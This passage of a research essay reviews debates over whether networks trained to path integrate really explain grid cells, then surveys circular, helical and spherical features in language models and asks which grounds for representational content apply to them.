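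The lattices were less like a rat's. They had few repeats, and in a square arena they were usually rectangular, whereas rats' lattices are triangular even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggest that laboratory rats may differ because they have lived in spaces of other shapes, and that rats raised in a single square room might develop square grids.

The task produced the lattices only when the researchers also added noise to the units, set the speed signal to zero for much of the time and penalised high activity.

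Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature* the same year. Its targets (the outputs it had to learn to produce) included the activity of simulated place cells. Each cell's activity peaked at one spot and fell off with distance along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The grid-like units developed in a layer where dropout switched off a random half of the units during training. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, quote the Banino paper as saying that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher and colleagues later found that the supposed lattices were no more regular than smoothed random noise.

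### Where the triangles come from

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) offered a theory of when lattices should appear. They used different targets, namely simulated place cells whose activity is high at one spot and dips below baseline in a ring around it.

The theory starts from the targets. A network with limited resources does best to carry the patterns that account for most of the variation in what it has to produce. Any pattern across the floor is a sum of waves of different lengths, so the wavelength that is strongest in the targets should dominate the units' activity. For targets made by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one, the strength of wavelength λ is proportional to

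[A exp(−σ_E² k²/2) − B exp(−σ_I² k²/2)]², with k = 2π/λ.

Here σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the narrow and wide Gaussians, and A and B are the total amounts of excitation and inhibition. Take a narrow Gaussian 12 cm wide. The table compares it on its own (A = 1, B = 0) with the same Gaussian after subtracting an equal amount of inhibition that is 24 cm wide (A = B = 1):

| Wavelength | Flat (no wave) | 200 cm | 80 cm | 40 cm |
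|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian alone | 1 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| With surround | 0 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

With plain Gaussian targets, the strongest pattern is uniform activity across the floor rather than a lattice. Adding the surround makes waves with a wavelength of about 80 cm the strongest pattern.

Waves of this length are equally strong in every direction, and a single one would give stripes. The pattern is triangular instead because firing rates can't be negative. A wave that swings between −1 and 1 needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going below zero. Two such waves at right angles, which make a square lattice, need a baseline of 2. But three waves 60 degrees apart, with crests that meet, never add up to less than −1.5, so they need a baseline of only 1.5, half as much per wave. Their peaks form a triangular lattice.

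In their review of such theories, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) credit this kind of efficiency argument to Dordek and colleagues. Sorscher's group instead argues from how the waves interact. Cutting off negative firing rates in effect multiplies waves together. The product of two waves 60 degrees apart includes a third wave of the same wavelength, which the targets also favour. Two waves at right angles produce only waves with shorter wavelengths.

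In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop triangular grids and fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

The calculation above does not involve movement. It predicts lattices from the shape of the targets, whether or not the network has to integrate anything.

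### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training method and the targets. A network passed the tracking test if its error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of how well a firing map matches itself after a 60-degree rotation. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grids more common.

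Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had even one grid-like unit. No grids appeared when the networks were trained to output coordinates, distances and angles, or plain Gaussians. The grids depended on one particular target, a difference of softmaxes. A softmax scales numbers so that they add up to 1, so subtracting one softmax from another makes excitation and inhibition cancel overall, as in the second row of the table.

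Earlier papers had described the targets as a difference of two Gaussians with equal peaks, although their code used softmaxes. The difference matters because, with equal peaks, a Gaussian twice as wide covers four times the area, so A is 1 and B is 4. The flat pattern then has a strength of (1 − 4)² = 9 and is again the strongest. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids from such targets. They then adjusted the two peaks within the range where the theory allows lattices. Of 1,086 runs, one did better than the softmax networks, but two runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly.

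Even with the favourable targets, nearly every network developed only one module, and the width of the targets set its spacing. In the formula, doubling both widths doubles the winning wavelength. The networks therefore don't explain why a rat has several modules or why their spacings have the ratios they do.

Real place cells also differ from the targets. Their firing fields vary in width, and many cells have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each target an average of four firing fields, with widths from 6 cm to 1 metre, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but developed no grids. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used data from real place cells to test the theory's assumptions that each cell has an inhibitory surround and that the population covers every part of the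 floor in the same way. They concluded that both assumptions are probably false, and that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in the networks.

### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were entirely consistent with their theory. They wrote that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. This is a reasonable defence of the theory. Networks without grids don't count against it if they were trained with settings for which it predicts none, and the proportion of networks with grids depends on which settings the experimenters try.

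According to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 rejoinder, Sorscher's group also treated the criticism in their reply as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning. To answer it, they showed grids at target widths from 11 to 13 cm. They also released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced square lattices.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that they had mainly objected to the papers crediting path integration for a lattice that the targets put into the network, not to fine-tuning. They pointed out that in the 2019 paper, Sorscher's group had obtained grids from a simple network that received no velocity signal and only had to reproduce the same targets. They also repeated their tests on larger networks, with target widths from 8 to 20 cm, and grids still appeared and disappeared with small changes. When they reduced the dropout, the square lattices from Gaussian targets disappeared, but the networks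 tracked position just as well.

They also disputed that the theory had predicted everything, and called it "occasionally suggestive". Some networks inside the favourable range failed to develop grids, and others, whose units could not have negative firing rates, developed square lattices as well as triangular ones.

Both sides therefore agree that the targets matter, though they disagree about how reliably the right targets produce grids. Their agreement weakens the original argument more than their disagreement does, because few networks that track position develop grids without the special targets, and a network that tracks nothing can develop grids with them. In either case, a lattice is weak evidence of position tracking. Explaining the rat's grid cells this way requires evidence that something in the rat's brain plays the role of those targets.

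### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains a different feature of grid cells, which is that all the lattices in a real module share one orientation. Several theories produce triangular lattices by requiring only an efficient code for position, but the lattices within one population then typically fall into two groups, with orientations about 30 degrees apart. When researchers add path integration to the same models, the lattices line up.

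To see why, suppose that g(x) is the population activity at position x. Path integration requires a rule that turns it into the activity one step further on, and the same rule has to work everywhere:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Suppose two units have activity cos kx and sin kx at position x on a line, with a wavelength of 40 cm. After a step of 10 cm, a quarter of a wavelength, the first unit has the negative of the second's old value and the second has the first's old value, wherever the step began. By contrast, if each cell in a population fires at several scattered places, knowing that one cell is active and that the animal has moved north doesn't determine which cell should fire next. The network would have to learn the answer for each combination of active cells.

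Grid cells in a module fire on lattices with the same spacing and orientation, so their combined activity is the same at places one lattice period apart. This is an inefficient way to encode position alone, and rotating some of the lattices would usually improve the code. The lattices' alignment is therefore better evidence of path integration than their triangular shape.

How many modules appear depends on how the model scores its code. A linear measure goes on rewarding greater separation between places that are already easy to tell apart. A nonlinear one stops, so that the model works on the places it still confuses. Dorrell and Whittington report these best codes when neurons are scarce:

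| Measure | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with single fields | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, single-field place cells are best in all four cases. The result also depends heavily on one nonlinear measure, which Dorrell and Whittington's group proposed. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules arise without being built in, and both use it. One of those models comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics of the earlier networks, who have since obtained grids by adding different requirements to path integration.

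Triangular grids also emerge when a network must represent equal short distances on the floor as equal distances between activity patterns. The rejoinder cites independent work from 2022 in which networks with Gaussian targets developed lattices only with this requirement.

In 2026, Dorrell and Whittington wrote that the literature largely agrees that grid cells are a precise code for position that supports path integration under biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. They concede that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary in ordinary recurrent networks. Xu and colleagues also say that what selects the triangular pattern is an open problem. Researchers therefore agree much more on why the cells in a module share a lattice than on why the lattice is triangular.

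### The units that do the work

Even if path integration did produce the grid units, the network might not need them to path integrate. Schøyen and colleagues (2023) examined this in trained agents, and Pettersen and colleagues reached a similar result. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the networks could track position without the grid cells. The networks also contained band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, and these seemed to update the position estimate.

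In 2025 Chu and colleagues explained how the trained networks integrate movement. The networks split movement on the floor into movement along two directions. For each direction, a ring attractor sums the steps, and its cells fire in stripes because they track only that direction. Grid units combine the stripes, and these units appear because the training objective favours grid patterns. In the attractor model of the grid torus, by contrast, grid cells help move the activity. The connections that Vollan and colleagues inferred in rats fit that model, so the trained networks and the brain probably integrate movement in different ways.

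The premise that other tasks seldom produce such cells is also in doubt. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as a sign that the grid code is generally useful. It could equally mean that the criterion for grid-like behaviour is too loose, since smoothed noise had matched the lattices in Banino and colleagues' network.

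In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love studied vision networks built to recognise objects. When they fed the networks views from different positions in a virtual room, they found many units that resembled place cells, border cells and head-direction cells. Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random connections. This is probably because the view changes smoothly as the viewer moves or turns, so the activity of a unit that responds to the view also varies smoothly with position and heading. The researchers could still decode position after excluding the most place-like units. A place-like tuning curve shows at most that a unit's activity carries information about position.

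A close match to brain recordings doesn't settle the matter either. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues reported that activity in path-integrating networks predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a network's success at this rose with its effective dimensionality,

(Σ λ_r)² / Σ λ_r²,

where λ_r is the variance of the activity along the r-th independent axis. Four equal variances give 4, while a single dominant one gives a value near 1. A network with more varied activity gives the statistical model more patterns to combine, so it could fit the mouse well without working like one. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation so far.

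### Function and content

When grid cells emerge in a trained network, they can show that a grid code is a good solution to a specified problem under specified limits. This makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that selection or learning favoured grid cells for path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different objectives can share a solution, and that one objective can have several. Interventions in animals give stronger evidence about the brain, as with the mice that lost normal grid firing and became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington note that mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease also have disrupted grid cells and path integrate poorly, though such mutations are unlikely to affect grid cells alone.

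The trained networks are still useful for thinking about content, because we know their whole history. On Shea's theory, training supplies a task and a standard of success, so a network that reports the wrong position has made an error. But that standard doesn't settle what each unit contributes. The grid units in Schøyen and colleagues' agents vary with position, form a lattice that corresponds to the floor, and got their tuning from training. They may help the network match the shape of its targets. But if the network can track position without them, their correspondence with the floor doesn't explain why it succeeds.

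Removing units is an imperfect test, because other units may take over or the damage may spread. Shifting their activity would be more informative, as it would be for a mouse's grid modules. If Chu and colleagues are right, shifting the grid units' activity by the equivalent of 10 cm should disturb the network's output only briefly, because the band cells would soon restore the old pattern. Shifting the band cells' activity by the same amount should leave every later position estimate off by 10 cm.

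## Circular and helical features in language models

Researchers trained the grid-cell networks to track position, so they knew which variable to look for in the networks' activity. Language models learn only to predict text, but researchers have found circles, helices and a sphere in their activity, and have changed the models' answers by moving the activity along some of these shapes.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons then adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. The last token's final vector determines the probability of each possible next token. A token's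 vector at one layer is the counterpart of population activity. Each layer passes the vector on to the next, so unlike the bump in a ring attractor, it doesn't need feedback to keep it in place.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

A circular feature is a set of activation vectors that lie on a loop in the order of a cyclic variable. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) reports circular features for weekdays and months in two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle needs two directions, whereas many researchers had assumed that a model represents each feature of a text along only one.

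To search for these features, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a feature is a circle, the dictionary needs many similar directions to cover it. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the vectors using one group at a time, and examined the shape the points formed. They also tested whether each shape could be split into two independent coordinates, or into two features that never occur together. A circle can't be split into independent coordinates because each horizontal value allows at most two vertical values. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century all ranked in the top 28 on these tests.

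Engels and colleagues then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and counted the correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. For the two larger models, the researchers tested whether the circle affects the answer. They numbered the weekdays from 0 to 6 and fitted a linear map from the weekday token's vector to the point

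(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α is the day's number. They could then replace Monday's point with Thursday's and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. If the model relies on the circle, "Two days from Monday is" should now lead to "Saturday". In early layers, this kind of change shifted the models towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole vector did.

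The team also tested points that no weekday normally occupies, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Putting "very early" or "very late" before a weekday also moved its point towards the previous or next day, so positions between two days on the circle correspond to times between them.

### Adding without turning the circle

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix. In a simple helix with a period of 10, the number a has the coordinates (a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)). The first coordinate gives the number's size and the angle gives its last digit, so 14 and 24 have the same angle but different first coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their angles, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. To add 6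 and 8, for example, the angles 216 and 288 degrees are summed to get 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 4, the last digit of 14.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. A model could instead do calendar arithmetic in the way described above, by turning the weekday circle two-sevenths of the way round to add two days. Engels and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a model does this, because it changes the starting day, not how the model adds.

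Feucht and colleagues found the part of the vector that carries the sum at layer 18 and copied it from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. When they copied it from a month question into an addition problem, the model answered with the month question's sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The model also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently at this layer, although both lead to September.

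The model computes the sums using circles with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and none with a period of 7 or 12. Several periods together identify a number, much as several grid modules identify a place. A circle for the answer's month or weekday appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has added the numbers.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, since replacing Monday's point on the circle with Thursday's could change the number that enters the sum. The circle would then supply an input to the calculation, but the model wouldn't calculate by rotating the circle. Mistral may still work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama.

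### Following the curve or cutting across it

Many researchers steer a model's output by adding something to one of its vectors, usually moving the vector in a straight line. If the seven days of the week lay on a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days are. That midpoint would be close to the average of all seven days, where the model's vectors don't normally lie.

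Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this method with steering along the curve. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28, where the answer's circle has formed. For each day of the week, they averaged the vectors from all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating each set of probabilities as a point. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

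For every pair of days, the team replaced the model's vector with each of 50 points along a path from one day to the other, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of the team's tasks, words unrelated to the question became more probable near the midpoint than any single answer.

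To measure how unnatural an output is, Wurgaft and colleagues used its distance from the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

−log Σ_i √(p_i q_i),

which is zero when they are identical. Added up along the path, the distance was lower for the curve in all four tasks:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
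| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through normal outputs and searching for vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, the vectors they found followed the original curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

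The curve therefore affects what the model outputs. But layer 28 is near the end of the 32-layer model, and the vectors there already encode the answer. The results show how the model turns a position on the curve into a word, but they don't show how it reaches that position.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a language model builds and uses a curved feature. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width, such as source code and old emails. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

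In one example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the word is "tin", which fits. The model therefore needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of a word it hasn't yet produced. When the team wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

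The researchers averaged the vectors after layer 1 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six axes to capture 95 per cent of the variation. Along the first three axes, the curve looks like a helix. A linear formula could still recover the count from the vectors with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line.

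A separate direction for each character count would take 150 dimensions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts were extremely long. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that each cover a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. They liken these features to the place cells that represent an animal's position on a track.

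To test whether the model uses the curve, the team deleted the six dimensions that contain it. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed little otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for other counts in these six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Building the count and finding the edge

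Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Early in a line, a counting head attends to the last line break, but further along it spreads its attention over recent tokens. How strongly it attends to the break therefore roughly reflects how many tokens have passed since then, and a token averages about four characters.

A head might attend only to the line break for the first 4 tokens, then spread its attention over up to 8 more. At about 4 characters per token, it contributes a signal for about 4 × 4 = 16 characters while it attends to the break, and for about (4 + 8) × 4 = 48 once the break is out of range. The head also adjusts its signal if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each first-layer head moves the vector along a nearly straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so their sum traces a curve. Five first-layer heads estimate the character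 count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

The line-break tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line that has just ended. To detect the edge, the model has to compare a position on one curve with a position on the other. Attention heads are suited to this because they attend most strongly where a vector computed from the current token matches a vector computed from an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate the two curves so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. If both curves were simple circles on which each character added an angle ω, the strength of the match would be

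cos(ω(w − c − e)),

where w is the line width, c is the count so far and e is the head's offset. The match is strongest when e characters remain, whatever the width. This wouldn't work if the count and the width were distances along a straight line. The head would then multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the line filled up, with no peak near the edge.

A boundary head can give the same response on either side of its peak. For example, one head in the model responds similarly when 5 and 17 characters remain. The model therefore combines several boundary heads with different offsets, and their summed output distinguishes all the distances near the edge. The fly's steering circuit also uses shifted copies of a signal.

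Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When these two quantities are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers used such a boundary to predict line breaks in real text, and it scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The researchers didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. They also say their first attempts failed because they trained decoders for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line width and current position. They learned from the dictionary features which quantities to separate.

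### Strings that make the model miscount

If counting depends on attention to the last line break, drawing attention away from it should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads also attend to the string "@@". This string is a divider in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting characters from it.

When the team put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both the string and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line correctly. The string also caused errors when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lengths was shorter.

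They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code or dividers. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to reduce the probability of a line break more, from its original 0.79. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the team predicted a specific mistake from the way the heads work.

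### Where the circles come from

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace circular features, such as the weekday circle, to how often words occur near each other. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. The need to do arithmetic probably doesn't produce these circles, because GPT-2 has a weekday circle that it can't use for arithmetic.

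Their proof concerns word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector based only on the words that appear near it. For words i and j, the important quantity is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated.

We can see how a circle results from a made-up table of M for the four seasons:

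| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. The coordinates of the word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that keep their shape when multiplied by the table. For example, suppose the seasons have the values 1, 0, −1 and 0. Spring's row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and summer's gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Autumn's gives −0.8 and winter's gives 0, so the table scales the pattern by 0.8. It scales the pattern 0, 1, 0, −1 by the same amount. With these two patterns as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which puts the seasons in order around a circle.

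The pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 also keeps its shape, but returns at only 0.4 times its size. As a third, smaller coordinate, it lifts spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. (A pattern with the same value for every season only moves all four points together.) For the months, the coordinates of month j are

a₁ cos(2πj/12), a₁ sin(2πj/12), a₂ cos(4πj/12), a₂ sin(4πj/12), and so on.

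The first pair makes the circle, and if co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval grows, the later pairs are smaller and add ripples. For an open sequence such as historical years, a similar calculation gives a rippled curve with two ends. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model.

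Word embeddings built from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table still placed the months in order on a circle after every month–month entry was deleted, which simulates a text in which no sentence mentions two months. ("May" was left out because it is also a common verb.) The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not.

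This test used word embeddings, so it doesn't show that a large language model trained without such sentences would form the same circle. The theory also doesn't cover how context changes a word's vector. In a language model, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### From months to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging words that leaves their co-occurrence statistics the same, such as replacing each month with the next. The symmetry determines which shapes the word vectors can form, and the text determines how large each shape is.

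One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. How often two chords occur together stays roughly the same when both move up by the same interval, or when an inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Together these symmetries account for 82 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The chords' vectors matched the predicted positions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

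Their other new example is a sphere, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had reported in July in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear formula fitted to the other objects could estimate X's position on the sphere of the night sky. At best, the median error was 12 to 21 degrees, depending on the model; for comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. With more general prompts about the same objects, the sphere was much weaker.

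Storan and colleagues explain the sphere by assuming that how often two objects co-occur depends only on the angle between them in the sky. Three coordinates then place the objects on a sphere, and further groups of five and seven coordinates add ripples, as the later pairs do for months. They found these groups in the expected order in five of the seven models. In one large model, the angle between two objects accounted for about half of the variation in how similar their vectors were, so the symmetry is only approximate.

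A fainter version of the sphere appeared in word embeddings from four stargazing guides, which total only 131,000 tokens. The average similarity to the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects and 0.92 in the language model. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap. But the team chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them was related to distance in the sky, so the result shows that text can contain enough information to produce the sphere, not that astronomy writing usually does.

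It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, the model in which the sphere had been hardest to find placed over 70 per cent of the objects within a degree of their true positions. This was far more accurate than the positions that could be read from the sphere.

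## Which grounds for content carry over to language models

The language model that placed stars accurately probably didn't rely on the sphere in its activity, which suggests that a shape inside a model can match something in the world without representing it. The five grounds for content can help us tell which features of language models represent something, and what they represent.

### Five cases compared

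The table applies the grounds to the fly's compass, the head-direction cells of rats and mice, a grid module, and two features of language models: the circle of weekdays and the curve for the number of characters in a line.

| | Fly ring | Rodent ring | Grid torus | Weekday circle | Line-length curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | With heading | With heading | With position within a tile | With the day a text names | With characters since the line break |
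| Structural correspondence | Order of headings | Order of headings | Layout of a tile, sometimes distorted | Order of the calendar | Order of the counts |
| Intrinsic dynamics | Strong evidence | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Downstream use | Strong evidence | Good evidence in some tasks | Some evidence | Strong for single days, weak for their order | Strong evidence |
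| Selection or learning | Plausible; the offset is learned | Plausible | Plausible | Training, but perhaps as a by-product | Training to predict text |

All five cases show covariation, but the weekday circle covaries with the day a text names, not the day on which it was written, since people write "Monday" on every day of the week.

The structural correspondences are also real. The weekdays lie round a circle in calendar order, which is unlikely to be an accident because 360 orders are possible. The line-length curve is ordered too, but it has two ends because line length doesn't cycle from 150 characters back to one.

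The evidence for intrinsic dynamics is strongest in the fly, where a bump of activity stayed in place after the laser that created it was turned off. In rodents, the evidence comes mainly from head-direction cells and grid cells, which keep their relations to one another during sleep.

Moving the bump of activity in the fly's brain makes the fly turn. In rats, drift in head-direction cells predicts homing errors in the dark, though rats' behavior sometimes doesn't follow these cells when other cues are available. Mice without normal grid firing path integrate poorly, but the genetic change that disrupted their grid firing also affected other neurons. In the language models, replacing the point for Monday with the point for Thursday changed the answer, and replacing the point for one character count with the point for another changed whether the model broke the line.

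The weekday experiment shows that later layers use the position of each day, but not that they use the circular order. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a day or month, and the model's mistakes fit this account. It answered 82 per cent of month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year. Most of its errors in such calendar tasks came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December", even though on a circle the step from December to January is like any other. With intervals of up to two years, the model sometimes computed the right sum and still gave the wrong month. The sum for twenty months after October, for example, is 10 + 20 = 30, which stands for June. In 63 per cent of tests on questions the model had answered wrongly, its activity carried the correct sum.

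A list that gives each month a number would work as well as a circle for this calculation. The order may matter for other tasks. When a model is unsure of a weekday, it gives much of the remaining probability to the neighbouring days, which could help it predict text that leaves the day uncertain.

The history of a language model is better documented than the evolution of the fly's compass, because the model's developers know exactly what its training rewarded. But knowing what the whole model was trained to do doesn't establish a function for each feature. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle that it can't use for arithmetic, and the circle may only reflect which words occur together. The case that the line-length curve has a function is stronger, because deleting it mainly harms the prediction of line breaks, which are common in the training text.

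### Does a language model hold a state in place?

A ring attractor corrects disturbances that change the bump's shape but keeps those that move the bump along the ring, and it does both without any signal about direction.

Within one pass through a transformer, a state can persist simply because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. A feature's survival from one layer to the next is therefore not evidence of an attractor.

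Some experiments suggest that the layers also correct disturbances. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) summarised the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions, moved them to points on a grid, and let the remaining layers run. Vectors moved at layer 7, 15 or 23 drifted back towards their usual path, but those moved at the first layer or near the last often ended up far from it. They call the behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor", but they tested only a single short prompt. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise reports that the trace of an added vector shrinks exponentially over later layers.

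These are returns to the original state, whereas a compass bump pushed along the ring in the dark stays at its new position. The return could also come from outside the vector, because attention heads keep bringing in information from earlier tokens and might rewrite what the experimenter removed, much as a visible landmark brings a bump back. An experimenter could rule this out by stopping the heads from reading earlier tokens after the disturbance, which would be like hiding the landmark by turning off the light.

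Layers also partly undo one another without experimental disturbance. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the same vector. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have length 10, the second cancels 2 units of the first. The effect developed during training, and strengthening one layer's contribution made the next layer correct it more. The researchers suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't suit the context. Unlike storing an angle in a ring attractor, this process doesn't involve a continuous family of states that can each persist.

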